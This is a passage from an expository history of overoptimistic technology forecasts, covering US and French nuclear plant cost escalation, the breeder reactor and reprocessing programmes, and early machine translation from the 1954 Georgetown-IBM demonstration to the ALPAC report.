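The trouble began with reactor size. Utilities ordered reactors of 600 to 800 megawatts in the mid-1960s and 1,000 megawatts or more by the early 1970s, because they expected bigger plants to be cheaper per unit of output. A plant took at least five years to build, so they ordered the large ones before anyone had much experience running the smaller ones. By the time faults turned up in the smaller plants, the larger ones already had them.

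Builders also started work before engineers had finished the drawings. In some cases only 10% of the design was complete, according to Koomey and Nathan Hultman's essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*. If a late drawing puts a pipe where a concrete wall already stands, workers have to break the wall or the engineer has to redraw the pipe. Each utility also made its own arrangements with a reactor maker, an engineering firm and a builder, so two plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything else.

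Meanwhile, regulators were learning from the plants already running and issuing new rules, which were much more expensive to apply to a half-built plant than to one still being designed. They tightened the rules further after March 1979, when the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Inspectors moved onto building sites, and companies hired people to document that every weld and concrete pour complied. In interviews from the period, skilled workers at nuclear sites said they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours. They spent some of that time waiting for inspections and new drawings, but lost more than a quarter of it because bad management left them without tools and materials.

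Then the need for the plants shrank. Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand. US utilities had 27% more in 1974 and 35% more in 1975, and the figure stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Many utilities deliberately slowed construction because they didn't need the power yet and were running short of cash. The delays made the plants more expensive because interest on the loans kept accumulating. Higher costs raised electricity bills, so customers used less power, which gave utilities another reason to wait. Delays and budget cuts reinforced each other in a similar way in fusion research.

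The US nuclear boom was over before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for its end. By the end of September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine (Davis 2019, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*), and no reactor ordered after 1973 was ever finished. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40% of all US cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The accident did seriously harm plants that were then half built. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an AEI publication that charts 91 US and 66 French reactors, shows that the affected US plants took as long as 13 to 17 years to build.

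### What a delay costs

Interest deserves a worked example, because it can double the price of a plant without anyone pouring more concrete. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a plant costs $3 billion to build. The utility borrows $500 million at the start of each of six years, at 10% interest, and repays nothing until the plant opens. When it opens the utility owes

$500 million × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁶) = $4.24 billion

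If the builders finish on time but a dispute over safety keeps the plant shut for another six years, the utility's debt grows by a factor of 1.1⁶, or 1.77, to $7.52 billion, even if it spends nothing more on the plant. If the utility had known from the beginning that the plant would take twelve years to open, it could have borrowed $250 million a year and owed $5.88 billion. A delay costs the most near the end because the utility has already borrowed all the money.

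Some of that interest only makes up for inflation, which was very high in the 1970s. Some US interest rates reached 20% around 1980. At an interest rate of 5%, which is closer to a rate after inflation, the utility owes $3.57 billion if the plant opens on time and $4.79 billion, a third more, if it opens six years late. The utility also loses six years of electricity sales.

### Do the costs always rise?

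Researchers agree that US reactors became much more expensive, but they disagree about whether the increase was peculiar to a few countries or inherent to nuclear power.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 US plants. They used the *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in one night and pay no interest. Engineers often assume that the cost C of a technology falls as the total amount built, x, goes up:

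C ∝ x⁻ᵇ, learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

A learning rate of 20% means that the cost falls by a fifth each time the total capacity built doubles. Official forecasts for nuclear power usually assume a rate between 1% and 10%. Eash-Gates and colleagues found a rate of minus 115% for the United States, meaning that the cost multiplied by about 2.15 with each doubling. Experience alone was therefore not enough to bring the price down, but building reactors may not be what made them expensive, since regulations, wages and designs were also changing over the same years.

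Costs rose for each of the four standard designs that US utilities had built in large numbers, so the average over all plants does not hide a fall in cost for any of them. The first plant was the cheapest in three of the designs and among the cheapest in the fourth.

They also found that indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the cost increase for one common type of plant between 1976 and 1987. They attributed roughly 30% of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering directly with the work. The shell's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a whole plant, so this is a rough guide to how safety rules affected the cost of the rest of the plant.

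Costs rose even in France, which had one national utility, stable regulation and long runs of nearly identical reactors, 58 in all. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first generation of reactors and the last. The average building time rose from 63 months to 126. France also built too many reactors, because planners had expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000 and it used about 430.

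Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used newer figures from the French state auditors and found a smaller cost increase. They also found that costs fell when the utility repeated a reactor of the same size and type, but that the savings disappeared each time it moved to a bigger design. This fits Grubler's account, in which the last French model was the most troublesome.

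In 2016, Jessica Lovering and two co-authors analyzed construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank. Its summary of the study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, concludes that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Costs rose much less in several countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell steadily.

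Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), whose work this challenged, objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the price of anything that takes ten years to build. They said Lovering used a total of €73 billion for the French reactors, when a full count would be €83 billion, or €106 billion with interest. They also said that small experimental reactors from the 1950s, which make early costs look high, have little relevance to modern ones. South Korea was the only country where costs had fallen in recent decades, and its figures came from its own nuclear utility, with no independent audit.

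The objection about interest is the stronger one for judging what customers paid, but overnight cost is still the right measure of whether builders were getting better at building. Evidence from China has since strengthened Lovering's argument. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that overnight costs there halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, while they rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. China repeated a few designs, made more of the parts at home and kept its rules stable. Its state companies also borrow cheaply, and outsiders can't fully check their accounts. But construction times are hard to fake, and Chinese reactors take five or six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones.

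The price of building nuclear plants was not bound to rise everywhere, but an American utility in 1970 had no way of knowing that the United States would be one of the countries where it did. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission calculated that nuclear plants could still compete with coal even if they cost 40% more to build than expected. One survey of US plants begun after 1970, cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, found an average overrun of 241%, excluding interest.

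### Who paid

The reactor makers were the first to lose money. Between 1963 and 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at a fixed price, under contracts known as turnkey because the buyer had only to turn the key. They priced the plants to start a market, expecting to lose money on the early ones and earn it back on later ones. Their combined losses were about a billion dollars. By the time they stopped offering fixed prices, many utilities had mistaken those prices for the cost of building a plant and concluded that nuclear power was cheap.

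From then on the utilities carried the risk. They cancelled more than half of all the reactors they ordered. *The Nuclear Power Deception* (Makhijani and Saleska, 1996), a book attacking the industry's promises, counts 121 cancellations after 1974 and puts the loss at about $44.4 billion in 1990 dollars (more than $100 billion today), an average of about $370 million per reactor. The loss was much smaller for plants cancelled before construction began, and ran to billions of dollars for a plant abandoned near completion.

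State regulators decided, plant by plant, how much of the loss a company could pass on to its customers and how much its shareholders had to bear. Taxpayers also paid a share, because companies could deduct their losses from their taxes. Finishing a plant was not always better than abandoning it. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* reports that the Shoreham plant on Long Island took 12 years and $4.2 billion to build, and counts its completion among the industry's few recent successes. The plant never entered commercial service because local governments refused to cooperate on an evacuation plan, and Long Island's electricity customers spent decades paying for it.

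The worst failure was in Washington state. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities, set out to build five reactors at once for a region where demand was expected to keep growing fast. The estimated cost of the five rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. In January 1982 the consortium canceled the fourth and fifth, for which it had already sold $2.25 billion in bonds to the public.

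The bonds had looked safe because 88 utilities had signed contracts to repay them whether or not the reactors produced power. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities among them had lacked the legal authority to sign. The consortium defaulted the next month, which was then the largest municipal bond default in US history. Many of the bondholders were ordinary savers who wanted a steady income, and they got back only part of their money after years in court.

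The consortium never finished the first and third reactors either, but a federal power agency had guaranteed those bonds, so investors were repaid at the expense of electricity customers across the Northwest. The second reactor opened in 1984 and still runs. Although all five projects relied on the same demand forecast, an investor's losses depended almost entirely on who had guaranteed the debt.

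### The second revival

In 2001 the industry began to talk about a nuclear renaissance. Congress offered subsidies in 2005. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office wrote in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its study of nuclear power, that companies would probably build at least a few plants over the next decade. By early 2009 companies had announced about 30 new US reactors.

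Cost estimates for new reactors were already rising. In 2008 Progress Energy told regulators that two reactors planned for Florida, which were never built, would cost $14 billion, triple its estimate from little more than a year before, Grist reported. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) had compared the new projections with what 99 existing US reactors had cost, and warned that anyone forecasting a price far below the middle of the historical range needed to justify it.

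Utilities started only two new projects, each with two reactors. The owners of VC Summer in South Carolina abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The owners of Vogtle in Georgia expected to pay $14 billion but spent around $35 billion, and they finished the reactors in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Both projects used large factory-made sections that were supposed to speed up the work, but crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and had again agreed to limit what its customers would pay, went bankrupt in 2017.

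The Budget Office was therefore roughly right about Vogtle but wrong about the date. Another reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, did open in that decade, but the project dated from the first boom. It began producing power in 2016, 43 years after construction started, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

Governments and companies now expect a third expansion. The United States, where nuclear output has been flat since 2006, aims to quadruple its capacity by 2050, and more than 30 countries have pledged to triple the world's. Technology companies want the electricity for data centres. Most of the building so far is in China, which had 58 reactors running and more than 30 under construction in 2024, and has been approving about ten a year.

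Many American hopes rest on small modular reactors, which companies would make largely in factories. McKinsey's *Nuclear power*, an otherwise enthusiastic account, acknowledges that these are still at an early stage of commercialisation. The economic argument for them, as for earlier reactors, is that costs will fall as companies gain practice building the same design. The political scientist Roger Pielke quotes US Department of Energy estimates that a well-run first plant of a new design would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt, and that later ones may need to cost about $3,600 before many companies will buy them. Vogtle cost close to $10,000 per kilowatt. The department thinks it might take 10 to 20 reactors of the same design to reach the lowest price, so some companies would have to buy the expensive early ones. In the United States, however, the first reactor of a design has usually been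 the cheapest.

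## Breeder reactors and the plants built to serve them

The officials who forecast thousands of gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 also expected uranium to run short. Their solution was the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Governments spent tens of billions of dollars developing breeders, and Britain, France and Japan built chemical plants to supply them with plutonium. These plants were very large investments that depended on breeders arriving on schedule, and commercial breeders have still not arrived.

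### How a breeder makes fuel

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. In every reactor, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which is also a good fuel. The number of new fuel atoms a reactor makes for each one it uses is called its breeding ratio, which is about 0.6 for an ordinary reactor and above 1 for a breeder.

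For a reactor to make at least as much plutonium as it consumes, each fission must supply one neutron to cause the next fission and at least one more to make a new plutonium atom, and some neutrons always escape. Plutonium hit by fast neutrons releases about three per fission, which is enough. Designers therefore put a blanket of uranium-238 around a small plutonium core. Water would slow the neutrons down, so almost all designers chose liquid sodium as the coolant.

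Sodium carries heat well and doesn't need high pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water. In a breeder's steam generators, only thin metal separates the sodium from the water it boils. Repairs are also slow, because workers may have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and wash out the residue without causing an explosion, which can take months or years. At an ordinary reactor, they can take off the lid, flood the space above the fuel and work through the water.

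A breeder also needs plutonium to start. Suppose a large one uses about a tonne of plutonium a year at a breeding ratio of 1.16, the ratio French engineers measured at the Phénix prototype. It would gain 160 kilograms a year and take 36 years to accumulate the 5.8 tonnes that France loaded into its next breeder, Superphénix. That was too slow for planners, who expected nuclear capacity to double every decade.

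Planners intended to get the first plutonium for breeders by chemically separating it from the used fuel of ordinary reactors, a process called reprocessing. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so one core for a reactor like Superphénix required about 580 tonnes of used fuel, roughly what a one-gigawatt reactor discharges in 31 years. Anyone who wanted many breeders by 2000 had to build reprocessing plants long before then.

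### The forecasts

Enrico Fermi and other physicists discussed breeders in Chicago in April 1944, when they were unsure whether there was enough uranium even for bombs. A small experimental American breeder lit four light bulbs in 1951, and two years later the government announced that the reactor had bred plutonium. National atomic energy agencies then began setting dates for commercial use.

*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010), written for a panel of arms control experts, is the fullest history. Its overview is hostile to breeders, and the contributor who wrote its Russian chapter disagreed with the overview. But the forecasts it quotes come from the agencies themselves. The table adds a figure for US spending, in 2011 dollars, from *Fast Neutron Reactors*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

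| Country | Forecast, and year made | Spending on breeders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commercial breeders from 1984 (1969) | $16 billion to 1985 | Congress cancelled the demonstration plant in 1983 |
| Britain | 15 GW of breeders by 1986 (1968) | £2.4 billion by 1984, in 1982–83 prices | A 250-megawatt prototype that produced 9.9% of its possible output in its first ten years |
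| France | 20 large breeders by 2000 (1976) | $17 billion, 1960–86, in 2008 dollars | One large breeder, shut after 11 years |
| Japan | Commercial breeders in the 1970s (1956) | ¥1,480 billion, 1956–2007 | One prototype power station, which hardly ran |
| Soviet Union and Russia | Five 800-megawatt breeders in the Urals (early 1980s) | About $12 billion by 2004 | One of the five, which started in 2014 |

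The French forecast was part of a larger one. In December 1976 André Giraud, head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, told a conference in Washington that the world would have 540 commercial breeders by 2000 and 2,766 by 2025. Starting up 540 reactors the size of Superphénix would have required reprocessing about 310,000 tonnes of used fuel, or some 13,000 tonnes a year from 1976 to 2000. France's main reprocessing site, La Hague, was handling about 1,700 tonnes a year in 1997.

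Some forecasters were more cautious. Around 1975, the IAEA expected no commercial breakthrough for breeders before 1985, though it thought they would play a growing role by 2000. At a London conference in 1974, a physicist from Britain's state electricity company warned that breeders would cut the cost of a nuclear system by 5% at most, even if they cost no more to build than other reactors, which he thought unlikely.

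Japan repeatedly postponed the date by which it expected commercial breeder reactors. In 1956 planners expected them in the 1970s, about 15 years away. Officials moved the date to the 1980s in 1967, to the 2020s or 2030s in 1987, and by 2006 to about 2050, which was then 44 years away.

### Why the need disappeared

Between 1973 and 1976 the price of uranium rose from $6 to $40 a pound, which seemed to confirm that supplies were running out. France decided to build Superphénix in April 1976. But the price was high largely because buyers expected a great many new reactors. Utilities then cancelled many of those reactors, and geologists found much more uranium. By the time Superphénix started up in 1985, the price had fallen to about $15 a pound.

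Uranium is also such a small part of the cost of nuclear power that even a real shortage might not have been enough. Cochran and colleagues calculate that at $130 a kilogram, well above the usual price, it adds 0.3 cents to a kilowatt-hour. They think a breeder would cost at least $1,000 more per kilowatt to build than an ordinary reactor. If owners pay 10% a year on that money and run the plant 90% of the time, the extra cost per kilowatt-hour is

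$1,000 × 0.10 / (8,760 hours × 0.90) = 1.3 cents

The breeder's owner would spend 1.3 cents to save 0.3 cents. A separate estimate assumed that breeders cost only $200 more per kilowatt, and even then uranium would have to reach $340 a kilogram for them to break even.

The forecasts of scarcity and of rapid growth both failed between about 1976 and 1985. The belief that breeders would be reliable was less excusable, because early evidence contradicted it. In 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, decided to remove a leaking sodium-cooled reactor from the submarine *Seawolf*. He called such reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate" and hard to repair. In 1966 part of the core melted at Fermi 1 in Michigan, the first commercial American breeder. Repairs took four years, and in 1971 the reactor produced 3.4% of its possible output.

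### Superphénix and Monju

Superphénix, near Lyon, was the only breeder of full commercial size that anyone had built by 2010. French, Italian and German utilities shared the cost, which rose by 80% during construction. Opponents fought the project from the start. A protester died in a clash with police in 1977, and in 1982 activists fired five rockets at the building site.

The French breeder reactor Superphénix joined the grid in January 1986. In spring 1987 operators found sodium leaking from a tank through which all the fuel had to pass. The tank's designers had chosen the wrong steel, and nobody could repair the tank. Engineers took ten months to devise another way to load fuel, and getting approval for it took thirteen more. The firm that designed the reactor could not charge for its work until commercial operation began, so it had already laid off 430 of its 750 staff. The specialist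 who managed the tank's database had left, and the operators took some time to gain access to the database.

Superphénix restarted in 1989, but air got into the sodium the next year, and then snow brought down the roof of the turbine hall. A court cancelled the operating licence in 1991, and the government didn't issue a new one until July 1994. The reactor ran for the last time in December 1996. The following June a new government, which included the Greens, announced that it would abandon the project.

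In eleven years Superphénix produced 8.2 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 7% of what it could have. The World Nuclear Association blames politics for its closure. Politics did keep it from operating for three years, but leaving those years out raises the figure only to about 10%. A better argument in its favour is that it produced almost half of its electricity in its final year, so the operators may have been bringing its faults under control. By then it was very late to recover the money. The operator put the full cost, including dismantling, at 65 billion francs, or about 8 francs per kilowatt-hour, while state auditors valued the electricity at a quarter of a franc per kilowatt-hour.

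Monju, a 280-megawatt prototype on Japan's west coast, started up in 1994. In December 1995 vibration broke a temperature sensor in a sodium pipe, and about three tonnes of sodium leaked out and caught fire. The sodium was not radioactive and nobody was hurt, but the state corporation that ran Monju tried to cover up the accident. Public anger and lawsuits kept the reactor shut for more than fourteen years. It restarted in May 2010 but soon stopped again because of a mechanical fault. The government decided in 2016 to dismantle it.

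Monju cost ¥590 billion to build, almost 50% more than planned. Japan's electricity companies agreed to pay only what an ordinary reactor of the same size would have cost, ¥109 billion, so taxpayers carried most of the risk that breeders would be late.

None of the programmes produced a breeder that could compete on cost, and their total cost is uncertain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010), the press release for the 2010 study, puts spending on breeders at more than $50 billion. A similar figure in the study itself covers research on all fission reactors in the richer countries, but excludes Russia and most French spending. Still, the five national estimates in the table total more than $60 billion at roughly 2010 prices, so the press release's figure is probably not too high.

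### The reprocessing plants

Britain kept all its civil plutonium for the breeders it expected to build. In the 1970s it planned a reprocessing plant, THORP, at the Sellafield nuclear site, and a main purpose of the plant was to recover more plutonium. THORP cost about £1.8 billion and opened in 1994, the year the government closed its last breeder.

By then the plant had another use, because utilities in several countries were running out of room for used fuel and would pay someone to take it away. THORP's owners had sold its first ten years of capacity before it opened, mostly to foreign customers, and it stayed open until 2018. German and Japanese utilities also paid in advance for one of the large plants at La Hague. Reprocessing was therefore a much better investment than breeders, at least while the contracts lasted.

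Reprocessing plants kept separating more plutonium than breeders could use. Between 1987 and 1997, while Superphénix was mostly shut, La Hague quadrupled its output. In 1997 alone it separated about 17 tonnes of plutonium, roughly as much as all French breeders had ever used.

France now mixes much of its plutonium with uranium to make fuel for ordinary reactors. The reactors consume only about a third of the plutonium in this fuel, and what remains is harder for them to burn. France stores the used mixed fuel in the hope that somebody will eventually build fast reactors for it. Britain tried to make mixed fuel too, but its factory produced only about 14 tonnes in a decade and closed in 2011.

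Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has done worst. Its owners began building it in 1993, planning to finish in 1997. The cost has roughly quadrupled to about ¥3 trillion, and in 2024 they postponed completion for the 27th time, to the year ending March 2027. At full capacity the plant would add about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year to a stock Japan already has trouble using.

In 2010 the world had about 250 tonnes of separated plutonium left over from these programmes. That is enough for about 31,000 nuclear weapons at 8 kilograms each, the amount the IAEA assumes for a first bomb. Britain owns about 115 tonnes and decided in 2025 to turn it into a solid waste and bury it. Japan had 46 tonnes in 2010, most of it still in Europe, and has only slightly less now.

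### Why the programmes continued

Japan's power stations were running out of space for used fuel, and reprocessing gave them somewhere to send it. But reprocessing made sense as a long-term policy only if breeders would one day use the plutonium, so the government could not easily give up on breeders. Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the Japanese chapter of the 2010 study, adds that a 1967 law had set up a corporation to develop breeders, and that the commission supervising it usually approved its plans. Towns that accepted nuclear plants also received billions of yen a year. The local government around Monju was furious about the cover-up, but it opposed closing the reactor in 2016.

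France had little oil, gas or coal, and President Giscard d'Estaing compared the energy that breeders could extract from French uranium to Saudi Arabia's reserves. The Phénix breeder also made plutonium for French nuclear weapons, so it had value to the state whatever its electricity cost.

Britain stopped sooner, partly because the developer and the customer were separate organisations. The Atomic Energy Authority wanted a full-sized breeder, but the state electricity company would offer a site and not pay for the plant. In 1984 a parliamentary committee concluded that, after nearly thirty years, the programme was only about halfway to a commercial reactor and needed another £3.3 billion. In 1988 the government cut the programme's annual funding from £105 million to £10 million.

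### The defenders' case and the reactors of 2026

Supporters of fast reactors have some good evidence. Phénix generated about 60% of its possible output up to 1988, and France recycled plutonium through it several times. In a 1986 test at the American reactor EBR-II, operators disabled the normal shutdown systems and switched off the main cooling pumps at full power. The reactor shut itself down within about five minutes, without damage. Russia's BN-600 has supplied electricity since 1980, and the World Nuclear Association reports that it is said to have the best operating record of any Russian reactor. It had 14 sodium fires by 1997, but its designers had put the steam generators in separate compartments so that crews could repair one while the others ran.

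Supporters now also argue that fast reactors can destroy the longest-lived nuclear waste. They can in principle, but the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1996 that removing 99% of the material would be very expensive and take hundreds of years. The association itself accepts that fast reactors make economic sense only if uranium is fairly expensive or burning waste is worth the money.

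Russia is furthest ahead with breeder reactors. Its newer one, the BN-800, has run entirely on mixed plutonium and uranium fuel since 2022. But engineers have set it up to use more plutonium than it makes, and they have replaced the uranium blanket in the older BN-600 with steel. Both reactors still run, though neither now produces more fuel than it uses. Russia plans to pour the first concrete for a larger successor in June 2027.

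China started a 600-megawatt breeder in 2023 and is building a second. Its nuclear institute has projected at least 200 gigawatts of fast reactors by 2050, about twice the capacity of all US nuclear plants today.

India has the strongest reason to persist with breeders, because it has little uranium and plenty of thorium, which breeders can also turn into fuel. In June 2026 its small test reactor was supplying heat to a pilot hydrogen plant, according to The Week's *India advances clean energy push with world's first nuclear-powered hydrogen production facility* (2026). Officials said in 1990 that a 500-megawatt prototype would be running by 2000, but construction began only in 2004, with a new target of 2010. Operators started loading fuel in October 2024. Pereira's April 2026 report, *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough*, is probably about this prototype,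 which would make it about 16 years late against the 2010 target.

India's longer-term plans depend on how quickly its breeders can produce plutonium to start new ones. Its atomic energy department projected 199 GW of one type of breeder by 2052. The physicist M. V. Ramana found that the department had miscounted the plutonium. Even on the department's optimistic assumptions, about three years pass between loading plutonium into a new reactor and recovering a surplus for the next one. Allowing for this delay reduces the projection to 78 GW, or to 34 GW if cooling and reprocessing the used fuel take three years instead of one.

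## Machine translation from 1954 to the present

Machine translation eventually arrived, unlike commercial fusion and breeder reactors. In 1954 the leaders of the best-known project expected it within about five years, but it took roughly fifty years longer. Because it has arrived, we can see which critics were right and where the solution came from.

### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and a computer printed them in English. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project jointly with IBM. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic, but left believing that the field needed a practical experiment more than theory.

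*The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by the historian John Hutchins, is the fullest account. The program had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Dostert's team chose the just over sixty sentences in advance. Most described processes in organic chemistry, such as making starch from potatoes, and about a dozen dealt with general subjects.

The rules relied on numerical codes in the dictionary. Hutchins's slides, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, work through the Russian stem *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code, 121, made the computer check the code of the next item. The computer chose "coal" if that code was 221 and "angle" if it was 222. In the word *ugla*, the ending *-a* had the code 222, so the computer chose "angle". Another code on the ending made the computer print "of" before the noun.

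In 1954, Dostert forecast that within "five, perhaps three, years", or by 1959 at the latest, computers might well be translating in "important functional areas of several languages". He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight.

Newspapers exaggerated the forecast. The *Christian Science Monitor* told readers to expect a number of electronic "brains" translating all languages within a few years. The *New York Herald Tribune* predicted that the machine would eventually understand a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. Hutchins found no evidence that Dostert or his colleagues had predicted this. But reporters copied Dostert's dates word for word from IBM's press release, so they were not solely to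 blame. Few repeated the release's warning that even this tiny experiment took two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

### Why the method did not extend

Dostert's team had avoided most of the hard parts of Russian by using sentences with no negatives, questions, past tenses or subordinate clauses. The chemistry sentences followed a few patterns, so the team could have produced more of them by adding words to the dictionary. But most of the general sentences relied on dictionary entries that the team had written for a single sentence, and Hutchins concludes that nobody could have developed this part of the system further.

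Dostert guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which was far too few. A linguist working with 250 entries can check by hand that every code gives the right answer in every sentence. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a stem may have five meanings, the clue to the right one may be in the previous paragraph, and a new rule that corrects one sentence may spoil others.

The CIA began funding Georgetown in 1956, partly because Soviet researchers had started their own project. By then the team had given up the 1954 method and was splitting into groups that each tried a different one.

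### Bar-Hillel's argument

The best-known critic was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MT had hired in 1951 as the world's first machine translation researcher. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had already given up on translating literature by machine and hoped only to translate technical prose. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he told the US Office of Naval Research that it was unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and high-quality.

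*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) sets out Bar-Hillel's reasons. In his example, a little boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Readers know at once that this one is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel maintained that no existing or imaginable program could work that out.

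Most researchers thought that a program could settle the meaning of a word by examining enough of the words around it, as Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had proposed in the 1949 memorandum that started the field. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers. To understand "The box was in the pen," a reader must already know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, which isn't stated in the surrounding words. Looking for related words doesn't help either. A program that chooses the writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

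Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical" because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. People also know far more than any encyclopedia could list. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

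He accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers. But if any occur, a person has to check the whole translation, because nobody knows in advance where they are.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the share of the problem already solved. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settled sixteen words and left three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions would remain, and the job would look nearly finished. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times more effort than the first four-fifths, and thought a few percent could never be completed.

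Bar-Hillel's review *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) predicted that high-quality, partly mechanised translation could be on sale in the near future. He thought forecasts like Dostert's were doing harm because sponsors were passing up useful partial systems while they waited for a complete one. By 1962 his own forecast had become more extreme, and he wrote that the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

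### The ALPAC committee

In October 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on the machine translation research they had been funding. In April 1964 the Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. One of them, Oettinger, had already blamed the field's inflated hopes on "over-zealous propagandists" and wishful thinking by potential users (Oettinger 1963).

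ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared what the US government was paying for Russian translation. At the Air Force, translating 1,000 Russian words cost $36 by computer with human correction, $40 by staff translators and $33 by contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelancers, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English needs more words than Russian, so if 1,000 Russian words become 1,300 English ones, the freelancers cost about $21, still far less than machine translation. The $36 excluded overheads and the cost of the computer.

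The computer saved little money because people still had to correct the translation and put the pages back together, which made up more than 70% of the cost. The average document took 109 days, while the freelancers' office guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

ALPAC also reported a test of how well people understood Russian papers in each form. The table shows how much worse readers did than they did with an ordinary human translation.

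| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These results are better than the samples ALPAC printed would suggest. One system turned guinea pigs, which Russians call "sea piglets", into "maritime piglets".

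The committee also doubted that the government needed the technology. The freelancers' office had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation research. ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It advised the government to fund the study of language by computer as a science, along with practical work to make human translation faster and cheaper. Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the science.

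Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, gave the committee what was probably the best forecast of the period. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be possible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could get the basic knowledge it required.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended most US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. The Lighthill report of 1973 had a similar effect on British AI research. But some of the American decline came before the ALPAC report. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and the projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had closed by 1964. A few others lasted longer, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975.

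Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. His main criticism is that the committee considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and ignored businesses and every other language. Its advice was reasonable for the three agencies that had asked for it, but other people took it as a verdict on the whole technology. Hutchins also objects that ALPAC compared general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with the sentences from 1954, which were more readable because Dostert's team had built the program around them. He thinks spending on machine translation was nearer $12–13 million, because the $20 million included computer equipment and work on other subjects.

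### The wait

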